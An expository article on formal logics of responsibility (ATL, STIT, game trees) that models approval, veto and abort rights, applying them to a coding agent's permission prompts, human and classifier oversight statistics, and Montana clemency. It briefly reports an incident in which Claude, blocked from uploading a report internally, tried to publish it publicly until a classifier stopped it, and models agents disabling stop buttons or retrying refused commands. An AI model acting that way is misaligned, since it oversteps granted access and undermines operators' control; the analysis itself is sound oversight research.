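# Approval, veto and abort rights in formal logics of responsibility

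## Strategic ability and the meaning of "could have prevented"

A formal logic of responsibility is a mathematical language for statements such as "the operator could have prevented the accident" or "the operator made the accident certain". Philosophers of action began developing these logics in the second half of the twentieth century. Researchers on multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies several decision-makers in one environment, have since taken them up. Their models list the agents, the actions open to each agent at each point, and the result of every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan that fixes an agent's choice in every situation the agent may face. From the model and a record of what happened, one can calculate whether an agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm.

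A human operator's authority over a machine fits this kind of model because it consists of actions available to the operator at certain moments. Under an approval right, the machine acts only if the operator says yes, so doing nothing blocks the action. Under a veto right, the machine acts unless the operator says no in time, so doing nothing allows the action. An abort right lets the operator stop an action that has already begun. How a modeller formalises these rights can determine whether the operator "could have prevented" a harm.

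The responsibility at issue is causal. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, treat it as a necessary condition for legal and moral responsibility, and Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, deliberately leave intent, values and norms out of their analysis. An agent that is "responsible" in such a model has not necessarily done wrong. An agent also need not have a mind, since a machine "chooses" whenever its behaviour determines which of several possible courses events take.

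### A machine, an operator and a game tree

Suppose a machine can act or refrain. If it acts, an operator can stop it or let it run, and harm follows only if the operator lets it run. The stop always works; modeling one that may fail would require probabilities. A game tree shows these choices in order. One agent chooses at each fork, and each end point, or outcome, is labeled with the facts that are true there.

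```
machine ── refrain ──> Refrained (no harm)
   │
   └──── act ──> operator ── stop ──> Stopped (no harm)
                     │
                     └──── let run ──> Harmed
```

Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, computes who can secure what on such trees by backward induction, which means working from the outcomes back to the root. Pick a set X of outcomes, here the two without harm. The set win_a(X) then collects all points from which agent a can make sure that the game ends in X, whatever the other agents do. It is the smallest set that obeys these rules:

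1. Every outcome in X is in the set.
2. A fork that belongs to a is in the set if at least one of its branches leads into the set, since a can take that branch.
3. A fork that belongs to another agent is in the set only if all its branches lead into the set, since a has no say there.

For the operator, the calculation starts with the set containing Refrained and Stopped. It adds the operator's fork because "stop" leads to Stopped. It then adds the machine's fork because refraining leads to Refrained and acting leads to the operator's fork, both of which are already in the set. So the operator has the strategic ability to avoid harm from the beginning. The machine also has it at the beginning, since it can refrain, but loses it by acting, because the operator then chooses and could take the branch to Harmed.

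The same procedure also shows who can guarantee harm. At the root nobody can, because the operator might stop the machine after it acts, and the machine might never act. The operator can guarantee harm only once the machine has acted.

### The same example as a concurrent game structure

Trees suit agents who take turns. For agents who act at the same time, or systems with no fixed end, the usual model is a concurrent game structure. It has a set of states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and one action by each agent. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) add a record of the states that an agent cannot tell apart. They count only uniform strategies, in which an agent makes the same choice in all states that look alike to it.

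The example has four states: idle, running, safe and harmed. In idle, the machine can act or refrain, and the operator can only wait. In running, the machine continues, and the operator can either stop it, which leads to safe, or wait, which leads to harmed. Once the system reaches safe or harmed, it stays there.

The language for such structures is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in 2002. The formula that matters most for an operator's authority is

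⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬harm

The formula means "the operator has a strategy such that, whatever the other agents do, there is no harm now or at any later time". The double brackets hold the agent or group whose strategy is in question, G ("globally") means at every point from now on, and ¬ means "not". The order of the two claims matters, because the same strategy must work against everything the others might do.

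The formula is true in idle and in running. Removing "stop" from the operator's available actions in running makes it false in both states, although the machine, the harm and the operator's actual behaviour stay the same. An operator who waited, and would have waited in either case, could have prevented the harm in the original model but not in the edited one. The verdict therefore depends largely on which actions the modeller lists as available. The modeller has to decide, for instance, whether to include a stop button that nobody told the operator about.

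### Moments, histories and choices in STIT logic

ATL describes what agents can do, while STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", describes what they are doing. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) draws the contrast in these words. STIT logic grew out of work by Chellas, by Belnap and Perloff, and by Horty.

The basic model in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) is a tree of moments that branches only towards the future. A history is one complete course of events through the tree. At each moment, the agent's available actions divide the histories running through that moment into choice cells. By acting, the agent confines the future to one cell but does not settle which history in that cell will come about. An agent sees to it that something is the case if it holds on every history in the chosen cell.

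This condition alone would imply that everyone sees to it that two and two make four. Horty and Belnap's deliberative STIT therefore adds a negative condition, that the result does not hold on some other history through the same moment. In the example, the machine that acts does not deliberatively see to it that harm occurs, because its cell still contains a history on which the operator stops it. At the next moment, the operator's two cells contain one history each, so an operator who lets the machine run does see to it that harm occurs.

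STIT models also assume independence of agents. If one cell is chosen for each agent at a moment, at least one history lies in all the chosen cells, so no agent can make another agent's simultaneous choice impossible. If a machine can disable its own stop button at the same moment as the operator can press it, some history contains both actions, and the modeller must say what happens in that history. To remove the operator's option to press it, the machine must disable the button at an earlier moment, after which the operator has one cell fewer.

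### Two forms of responsibility

In July 2018 a four-year-old boy in Muscoy, California, shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the victim's grandfather, a convicted felon, for possessing a firearm and for child endangerment. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) use the two charges to distinguish guaranteeing an outcome from being able to prevent it. The grandfather guaranteed that he broke the law on felons and firearms by keeping a gun. He did not guarantee the child's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

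The endangerment charge illustrates counterfactual responsibility, which some papers call passive responsibility. Under Shi's definition for trees, agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ in an outcome if φ is true there and the path from the root to that outcome passes through at least one point in win_a(¬φ), the set of points from which a could have ensured that φ would be false. The definition is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Frankfurt named this principle in 1969 and disputed it. In the outcome Harmed, the operator meets the definition at both forks and the machine meets it at the root. When two or more agents are each counterfactually responsible, responsibility is diffused.

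The possession charge illustrates seeing-to-it responsibility, also known as active responsibility, which is harder to define on trees. Under one older proposal, an agent sees to φ if the agent follows a strategy that guarantees φ. Shi objects that such strategies often remain invisible, and that blaming someone for a plan never carried out comes close to punishing thoughtcrime. Another proposal assigns responsibility to the agent whose choice eliminated the last possibility of ¬φ. Every path to a φ-outcome contains exactly one such choice, provided φ was not bound to be true anyway. But suppose a doctor leaves a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days, then gives a cure that is certain to work on the seventh. The treatment removes the last chance of death, yet nobody would praise the doctor for guaranteeing the recovery, since the patient might have died on any earlier day.

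Under Shi's own definition, agent a is responsible for seeing to φ if a could guarantee φ at every point on the path, from the root onwards, and a made the choice that eliminated the last possibility of ¬φ. In the outcome Stopped, the operator meets both requirements for the absence of harm. In Harmed, nobody meets both for the harm. The operator made the decisive choice but could not have guaranteed harm at the root, because the machine might have refrained.

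That last verdict depends on where the model starts. If the machine's fork is removed and the tree begins when the operator has to decide, the operator can guarantee harm along the whole path and so becomes responsible for seeing to it, which is also the verdict of deliberative STIT at that moment. The machine no longer has counterfactual responsibility, because its fork is not in the tree. An investigator who starts the model when the warning reached the operator's screen, instead of when the machine acted, therefore moves responsibility from the machine to the operator.

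Whether one form of responsibility can be defined from the other depends on the setting. Naumov and Tao prove that in games where everyone chooses once and at the same time, counterfactual responsibility can be defined using seeing-to-it responsibility. An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harm when the harm occurred and he saw to it that he did not see to its absence. Belnap and Perloff called this pattern "refraining". Seeing-to-it responsibility cannot be defined from the counterfactual form in these games. Shi proves that on trees, which represent decisions made in sequence, neither form can be defined from the other, so a model of such decisions needs both.

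### Groups, before and after the harm

Sometimes only several agents together can prevent a harm, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues define responsibility directly for groups. A group is forward responsible for a harm in a given state if it has a joint strategy that avoids the harm whatever the others do, and no smaller group inside it has one. It is backward responsible if the harm has occurred, the group had such a strategy at some state in the history that led there, and no smaller group inside it meets these conditions. A designer can use the forward notion before deployment to identify who is able to prevent a harm, and an investigator can use the backward notion afterwards to identify who was able to prevent it.

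In philosophy, "forward-looking responsibility" can also mean a duty to bring something about, such as a student's duty to hand in an essay on time. Ramírez Abarca uses the term in this sense. An operator may have the power to stop a machine but no duty to use it, or a duty to keep a machine safe but no action that would do so. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬harm is false when the operator lacks the power to prevent harm, but it doesn't represent whether the operator has a duty to prevent it.

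Requiring the group to be minimal excludes idle members. Without this requirement, if the operator alone could stop the machine, then the operator and a passer-by also count as able to stop it together, as do the operator and the whole town. The 2018 logic of Naumov and Tao does not require minimality. It builds on Pauly's coalition logic, from 2001 and 2002, whose formulas state what a coalition can achieve in a single round of simultaneous choices. Naumov and Tao add a formula for blame, which is true when a statement holds and the coalition had a joint action that would have made it false whatever the others did. By one of their axioms, if a group is to blame, so is every larger group that contains it. This correctly describes the groups' power, but it means that the verdict on a large group provides almost no evidence about any one member.

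Yazdanpanah and colleagues are inconsistent about where minimality applies. Suppose a dispatcher must route a job to one of two desks, each with an officer who can stop it. The job goes to the left desk, the officer there lets it run, and harm follows. Before the routing, the two officers could guarantee safety only together, but after it the left officer could do so alone. Their definition rules out any group if a smaller part of it had the power to prevent the harm at any point in the history, so the left officer's later power disqualifies the pair. Their translation into ATL compares the group with its parts only at the same state, so the pair still counts because neither officer could guarantee safety alone before the routing. Their theorem that backward responsibility equals forward responsibility at some earlier state fits the translation but not the definition. Baier and colleagues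 test minimality across the whole course of play and prove a different link. They show that in games where no player forgets, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a backward responsible group for every course of play that ends in the harm, and no smaller group does.

### Two people, one stop

"Could have prevented" seems to have a plain meaning in the running example, where the operator needs nobody's help, but its meaning is less clear when prevention takes two people. Suppose the machine is already running and the stop works only if two operators, Ana and Ben, press their buttons together. Neither can see what the other does. Ana presses her button, Ben does not press his, and harm follows.

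On the guarantee reading, an agent could have prevented the harm only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Neither Ana nor Ben had such a strategy, because the other was free not to press. This holds for Ben even though Ana did in fact press. Only the two together could have guaranteed safety. The result is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible under the definition in use.

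The fixed-choice reading holds the others' actual choices fixed and changes only the agent's own. Ana pressed, so Ben could have stopped the machine and prevented the harm by pressing too. Ben alone is responsible, because nothing Ana did would have made a difference without his press. If neither had pressed, no individual would have been responsible on this reading either, because neither press would have helped without the other.

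The guarantee reading is more common. Shi, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, and both papers by Naumov and Tao use it. De Giacomo and colleagues use the fixed-choice reading for passive responsibility, a notion they trace to Lorini, Longin and Mayor in 2014. In their example, a robot does not water a plant on a day without rain. Given that it did not rain, watering would have saved the plant. Baier and colleagues define both readings, calling the guarantee version strategic and the fixed-choice version causal. They prove that the causal version coincides with the but-for test, under which a cause is something without which the result would not have happened. They also prove that every group responsible in the strategic sense contains a group responsible in the causal sense. The converse fails in the example of Ana and Ben, where Ben is responsible in the causal sense but no subset of the group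 containing only Ben is responsible in the strategic sense.

*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) uses a still weaker notion. It counts an agent as passively responsible, in the causal sense, if the outcome holds and the agent did not see to its opposite. The agent need not have been able to prevent anything. Nobody can have seen to the opposite of what actually happened, so for any outcome that holds, the condition is true of every agent, including Ana, who pressed, and a stranger in another town. The variant that requires the agent to have knowingly refrained from preventing the outcome does exclude some people.

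For Ana and Ben the definitions give these verdicts, with the model starting after the machine has acted:

| Definition | Source | Ana (pressed) | Ben (did not press) | Ana and Ben as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, guarantee reading | Yazdanpanah and colleagues; Baier and colleagues (strategic) | no | no | yes |
| Counterfactual, fixed-choice reading | Baier and colleagues (causal) | no | yes | no, since Ben alone suffices |
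| Seeing-to-it, one round | Naumov and Tao | no | yes | individuals only |
| Passive, without ability | Ramírez Abarca and Broersen | yes | yes | individuals only |

Ben is responsible in the seeing-to-it sense because not pressing made the harm certain, whereas pressing would have left it open. Naumov and Tao describe a similar case, in which two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Neither company could have saved the fish alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible, but each saw to their death. A model that uses the guarantee reading can therefore still hold Ben responsible, provided it also includes the seeing-to-it form.

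The guarantee reading has a more awkward consequence when responsibility is divided into shares. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide it using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds to the groups they might join. In their examples, two enemies separately sabotage a traveller's water, or two children both throw stones at a bottle, and each bears half the responsibility. The formula also gives Ana and Ben half each, because it measures each person's power, whether or not they used it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that a legal system could divide a sanction in the same proportions, in which case Ana would pay half the fine even though she did everything she could.

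However, the fixed-choice reading needs information that the guarantee reading does not. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which depends on how the others would have reacted. In an example by Baier and colleagues, three accident victims each need one helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another. In both versions of the example, only the first helps. If the other three would have done nothing regardless, they share the responsibility equally. If the fourth would have helped on seeing the third do so, the third bears two thirds of the responsibility and the second and fourth bear a sixth each.

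De Giacomo and colleagues address this difficulty by treating two cases separately. When the environment's strategy is known, one can test the agent's alternatives against it. When only the history is known, they attribute responsibility if at least one strategy compatible with that history would make the agent responsible, a standard that is easy to meet. For an operator and a machine, the missing information is often whether the machine would have started again after being stopped. Logs of a run in which nobody pressed stop are not enough to determine this, but the machine's program might be. Shi gives pre-programmed agents as an example of agents whose strategies can be visible.

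Ben's remaining defence is that he could not know that Ana would press. This defence succeeds under the guarantee reading but fails under inexcusable passive responsibility, De Giacomo and colleagues' stricter variant of the fixed-choice reading. An agent is responsible in this sense if they had an alternative that would in fact have prevented the harm and that was at least as good as their actual choice, whatever the others might have done. For Ben, pressing was such an alternative. It would stop the machine if Ana pressed and change nothing if she did not, so he did not need to know what she was doing to see that he should press.

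## A coding agent's permission request: approval against veto

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose an agent is tidying up a project and generates a command to delete a folder that appears to hold old test data but contains the only copy of a customer database. Under an approval right, the agent proposes the command and runs it only if the developer clicks "yes". Under a veto right, it announces the command, waits thirty seconds and runs it unless the developer clicks "no".

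Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a familiar example of the approval pattern. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the default settings made it ask before every file write and shell command. The veto version with a countdown is hypothetical.

### Two trees with the same shape

```
APPROVAL
agent ── drop it ──> Kept
   └──── propose ──> operator ── withhold ──> Kept
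                         └────── approve ───> Deleted

VETO
agent ── drop it ──> Kept
   └──── announce ─> operator ── veto ──────> Kept
                         └────── say nothing ─> Deleted
```

If the operator is attentive and fully informed, the approval and veto trees differ only in their labels. Each fork and outcome in the approval tree matches the one in the same position in the veto tree, with "withhold" matched to "veto" and "approve" to "say nothing". Matched forks belong to the same agent, and the same facts are true in matched outcomes. Shi's rules for win_a(X), the set of points from which agent a can make sure that the game ends in X, use only the owner of each fork, the places its branches lead to and the outcomes in X. The rules work back from the outcomes, so they add a fork to win_a(X) in one tree exactly when they add the matching fork in the other. Every agent therefore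 has the same strategic abilities in both trees.

Shi's two forms of responsibility depend only on these sets and on the path through the tree, so the verdicts are also the same. If the folder is deleted, the operator is counterfactually responsible, whether for clicking "yes" or for saying nothing. The coding agent is too, because it could have abandoned the deletion. If the operator refuses, the operator has seen to it that the folder survives. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove more generally that bisimulation, a looser kind of matching, also preserves responsibility.

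The equivalence extends to long sessions. If the coding agent makes a hundred requests, approving only the commands that read files has the same results as vetoing all the others. An operator who wants all hundred commands to run has to click a hundred times under the approval right and not at all under the veto right, but the trees don't count this effort. They also can't represent the common intuition that authorising a deletion is worse than merely allowing it.

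"Attentive and fully informed" is a strong condition because the operator has to see every request in time, understand what the command would do, and be able to answer either way.

### When nobody is at the keyboard

To drop the first part of that condition, add a state in which the operator is absent and can only wait. The concurrent game structure now has five states: idle, present, absent, kept and deleted. In idle, the coding agent either requests the deletion or drops the idea, which leads to kept. At the same time a third player, whom game theorists call Nature, settles whether the operator is at the desk when a request arrives. The next step depends on the right in force:

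| State | Operator's action | Result under approval | Result under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | clicks "yes" or "no", as the right provides | deleted | kept |
| present | waits | kept | deleted |
| absent | waits | kept | deleted |

At the desk, the operator can reach both results under either right. Away from it, only the default result, that of waiting, remains.

The ATL formula that separates the two models is

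⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬deleted

which is the formula from the running example with deletion as the harm. In idle, it is true under the approval right, because an operator who always waits is safe both at the desk and away from it. It is false under the veto right, because the coding agent may announce the deletion while Nature keeps the operator away. In the state present, the formula is true in both models, as the matching of the trees would lead one to expect.

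A default that protects the folder also blocks deletions that somebody needs. If the disk is full and the folder is rubbish, the relevant formula is ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩F deleted, where F means "at some point". The formula is true when the operator and the coding agent together can make sure that the deletion happens. In idle, it is true under veto and false under approval, because an absent operator cannot click "yes". Whoever chooses the default must therefore give up either this guarantee or the one that protects the folder.

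The default also affects who is responsible for a deletion. Under approval, the folder disappears only if the operator clicks "yes", so the operator is counterfactually responsible for every deletion. Under veto, the folder can disappear while the operator is away. The operator then had no strategy to prevent the deletion at any state on the path, and only the coding agent is counterfactually responsible. No human is responsible in this case, but it is not a responsibility gap under the definition in use.

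The result depends on the assumption that Nature controls whether the operator is present. If operators choose whether to stay at the desk, an operator with a veto right can also guarantee, starting from idle, that the folder is safe, by staying and vetoing. An operator who goes to lunch is then counterfactually responsible for what happens in the meantime. The longer the agent works, the longer the operator has to stay to avoid this responsibility. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Few people would call an operator negligent for leaving the desk during that time, but the formula is true whether the operator has to stay for five seconds or all night.

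### How closely users read the requests

A user can also be at the desk without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users do refuse things, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with.

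An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

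The experiment probably overstates how careless developers are with their own projects, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. These objections cast more doubt on the comparison between testers and software than on the decline over a session, which occurred within the same artificial setting.

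In surveys, people report being more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. The testers' results suggest that people overestimate how reliably they check requests, although the two groups are different and the survey did not measure behaviour.

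In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Code review can miss actions such as deleting a folder or reading a password, because they may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reports, so the percentages matter less than the finding that careful code review and careful approval are separate habits.

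For a user who clicks "yes" by reflex, an approval right works much like a veto right, because the command runs unless something makes the user stop and think. The trees do not show this change because they include the strategies available to an operator but not how likely the operator is to use them. A tester who approves the dangerous command at the second prompt therefore "could have prevented" it in the same sense as one who approves it at the sixtieth.

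### Choosing the mode in advance

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Its February study found full automatic approval in roughly 20% of new users' sessions and in over 40% once users had gained experience. In a model, this is an earlier fork that belongs to the operator:

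```
operator ── ask each time ──> agent ── drop it ──> Kept
    │                            └──── propose ──> operator ── withhold ──> Kept
    │                                                  └────── approve ───> Deleted
    │
    └────── auto-approve ───> agent ── drop it ──> Kept
                                 └──── run ──────> Deleted
```

If the folder is deleted on the lower branch, the operator is counterfactually responsible, even though they have no further choice there. At the root, they could have chosen to be asked each time and then withheld approval, which would have saved the folder whatever the agent did. Every path passes through the root, and Shi's definition counts the ability to prevent the outcome at any point on the path. The same argument makes the operator responsible for every later harm that the approval right would have let them block, however many steps later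 it occurs and however hard it was to foresee. But nobody saw to the deletion in Shi's sense, because the coding agent, which made the final choice, could not have guaranteed at the root that the folder would be deleted.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion through philosophical argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that checking an agent's every action would defeat the purpose of delegating to it, so the person in charge should set rules, limits and conditions for escalation beforehand. That person must then answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This duty to give an account, which Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, is different from blame.

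The distinction matters because almost everyone counts as counterfactually responsible. This includes an operator who chose to be asked and then approved the deletion, and one who chose automatic approval after making a backup, if the harm still occurred. The strategy that would have prevented the harm may be to refuse every risky command, which in some projects means doing without the agent. De Giacomo and colleagues' inexcusable passive responsibility is more selective, since it requires an alternative at least as good as the actual choice whatever the others might have done. Being asked each time and withholding approval meets that test if only the folder counts, but not if the operator's time also counts, because it would have been worse whenever the agent behaved well. The verdict on automatic approval therefore depends on how the modeller ranks the outcomes.

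Setting rules in advance may still leave many decisions for later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated working day. They chose "ask" for most rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, these policies blocked less overreach by the agent than either case-by-case approval or automated review, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

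Users who approve automatically may still watch the agent and interrupt it, which is an abort right. The February study, reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), found that interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9% of turns. The study covered millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

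However, interruptions are weak evidence of protection against destructive commands. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures in delegated work. The users considered more severe failures harder to notice. A deletion can also finish before anyone has read the line that shows it, so an abort right adds an effective fork only if there is time to use it.

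On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which the classifier reviews commands in place of the user, unless the user had already set another default. Automatic review, which users previously had to approve, now went ahead unless they vetoed it. The two arrangements give the same tree for users who read the notice. If users miss it, the modeller has to decide whether "switch back to manual" was an available action, and that decision determines whether those users are responsible for what happens in auto mode.

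The result changes if one person chooses the mode and another approves the commands. Suppose a company's administrator selects automatic approval for an employee who cannot change the setting, and the agent deletes the folder. The administrator could have chosen "ask each time", but the employee might then have approved the deletion, so the administrator had no strategy that guaranteed the folder's safety. The employee had none either, because the administrator might switch the prompts off. Together they had such a strategy, but the coding agent is the only individual that is counterfactually responsible.

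This verdict changes if the administrator could have forbidden the deletion outright. The administrator then had a preventive strategy that did not depend on the employee, and so is responsible. Yan notes that Claude Code allows centrally managed policies and "deny" rules that the application itself enforces. A designer who wants a human to answer for the agent's actions can let the administrator set such rules without changing anything for the employee.

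### Two ways to write a refusal

If the operator clicks "no", a modeller can represent the refusal in two ways. Action removal takes "delete" off the list of actions available to the coding agent in the next state. Effect override leaves "delete" on the list but changes the transition function so that choosing "delete" leads to kept. In a real system, the first corresponds to a tool that no longer offers the command, and the second to a tool that accepts the command and returns an error.

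If the states record only what has happened to the folder, no ATL formula distinguishes the two versions. The extra action in the override version leads to a state that the agent can reach anyway, so it doesn't change what any group can bring about. If the states also record whether the agent has tried to delete the folder, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F attempted is true after an override and false after a removal. Only in the override version can the agent try the command after a refusal, and it is then counterfactually responsible for the attempt because it could have done something else. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent respects refusals therefore needs the override version and a log. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

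Removing an action is also risky when other actions have the same effect. Taking the delete command off the list does not protect the folder if the agent can write a short Python program that deletes it. Anthropic also describes a permission rule that allows any Python command as essentially equivalent to one that allows any shell command. In an incident at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. To refuse the result rather than one way of reaching it, the modeller has to redirect every transition that leads to the state deleted. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems let users reject either a single action alone or the whole approach along with it.

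Removal also takes time. In a concurrent game structure, the actions available to an agent depend only on the current state, so a veto can shorten the agent's list only from the next state onwards. STIT logic has the same restriction because of the independence of agents. Suppose the operator chooses between vetoing and saying nothing at the very moment when the agent chooses between deleting and holding back:

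| | Agent deletes | Agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Operator vetoes | kept, with a failed attempt | kept |
| Operator says nothing | deleted | kept |

The veto can override the agent's simultaneous choice to delete, but it cannot remove that option, because the top left cell would then be empty, which would violate independence.

The timing also affects whether a silent operator sees to the folder's deletion. When the operator and agent choose simultaneously, the operator's silence does not guarantee the deletion, so the operator does not see to it. The agent does not see to it either, because the operator might have vetoed it. When the agent's announcement comes first, the operator's silence guarantees the deletion, so in deliberative STIT the operator sees to it. The operator is counterfactually responsible in both models.

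### Silence as an act

In STIT logic, an agent's choice cells cover every history through a moment, so an operator who ignores an announcement has still chosen a cell, the one without a veto. Plain STIT has no symbol to mark that cell as doing nothing. An operator who says nothing under a veto right sees to the deletion in the same sense as one who clicks "yes" under an approval right.

Plain STIT can express Belnap and Perloff's pattern of refraining. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) describes this pattern as "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting". The silent operator at the desk refrains from saving the folder. The absent operator does not refrain under deliberative STIT, because someone with a single choice cell cannot make a difference by choosing it. Plain STIT therefore distinguishes silence from absence, but not silence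 from a click with the same effect.

Absence also affects what an operator can be obliged to do. Van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". In the version that requires ability, an agent has a duty to secure a result only if one of the agent's present choices would guarantee it. An absent operator with a veto right has no such choice, and so has no duty at that moment to save the folder. A duty would have to apply earlier, such as when the operator decided to leave the desk.

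Horty and Pacuit add action types, kinds of action that can recur at different moments, to represent the difference between pressing a button and pressing none. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) explains that an action of one type may have different results at different moments. "No input" can then be a type of its own. The silent operator and the absent operator both perform it, but only the silent operator had another type available. If there is no input, the folder is kept under an approval right and lost under a veto right.

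Horty and Pacuit combine action types with knowledge in a new operator, kstit. According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), it means that an agent performs an action of a type that she knows guarantees the result. For example, a developer might use one tool that deletes a folder only if she approves and another that deletes it unless she vetoes, and be unable to tell which of them has put a request on the screen. If it is the tool with the veto right and she does nothing, she sees to the deletion in plain STIT but not in the kstit sense, because for all she knows "no input" would have kept the folder.

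*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) points out a drawback of the types, which is that moments an agent cannot tell apart must offer the same ones. In such a model, an operator who is unsure whether the thirty seconds have run out cannot have "press veto" available before the deadline but not after it. The modeller has to list it at both moments and give it no effect at the later one, which is effect override applied to the operator's own button.

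## Executive clemency in Montana: two approvals in sequence

Executive clemency pardons prisoners or shortens their sentences. Until 2015, Montana's Governor could grant it only if the Board of Pardons and Parole recommended it, a rule meant to prevent corruption and favouritism. In 1984, a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison without parole for murdering 17-year-old Kim Nees. Beach maintained his innocence, but once his appeals had failed, he could only ask for clemency. The Board and the Governor therefore each held an approval right over his release.

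In April 2014 Governor Steve Bullock took the unusual step of writing to the Board in support of clemency for Barry Beach, according to Montana Public Radio's *Governor Bullock Urges Clemency Recommendation for Barry Beach* (2014). A three-member panel of the Board still denied Beach's application unanimously that June, according to *Barry Beach*, a page by Centurion, an organisation that supported him.

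### Three outcomes

Shi models the procedure as a tree with two forks:

```
Board ── deny ──────> Denied (in prison)
  └───── recommend ─> Governor ── decline ─> Declined (in prison)
                          └────── grant ───> Released
```

The two forms of responsibility give different verdicts on each outcome:

| Outcome | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
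| Denied | nobody | Board |
| Declined | Governor | Governor |
| Released | Board and Governor | nobody |

In Denied, the Board had no strategy that guaranteed Beach's release, because the Governor might have declined a recommendation. The Governor never had a decision to make. So nobody is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. The Board did see to it that he stayed there, because it could guarantee his imprisonment from the start and its denial removed the last chance of release.

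In Declined, the Governor could have freed Beach by granting clemency. He could also guarantee at every point that Beach stayed in prison, because he could refuse any recommendation that reached him. He is therefore responsible in both forms. In Released, either approver could have kept Beach in prison, but at the outset neither could have guaranteed his release.

In Declined, the Board is also counterfactually responsible for the Governor's responsibility, because it could have prevented that responsibility by denying the petition. Shi calls this "higher-order" responsibility and suggests that it matters when the one who acted is not a proper subject of blame, as with children and their guardians or autonomous agents and their designers. Here it has little moral weight, because the Board could have spared the Governor this responsibility only by itself keeping Beach in prison.

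### Why Shi combines two definitions

Neither of the two older definitions of seeing to it handles this case well. Under the strategic definition, which is based on plans, a governor in Denied who secretly intended to refuse every recommendation would have seen to Beach's imprisonment, even though the case never reached him.

The achievement definition depends only on who removed the last alternative. In Released, it implies that the Governor saw to Beach's release, although the Governor could not have freed Beach without the Board.

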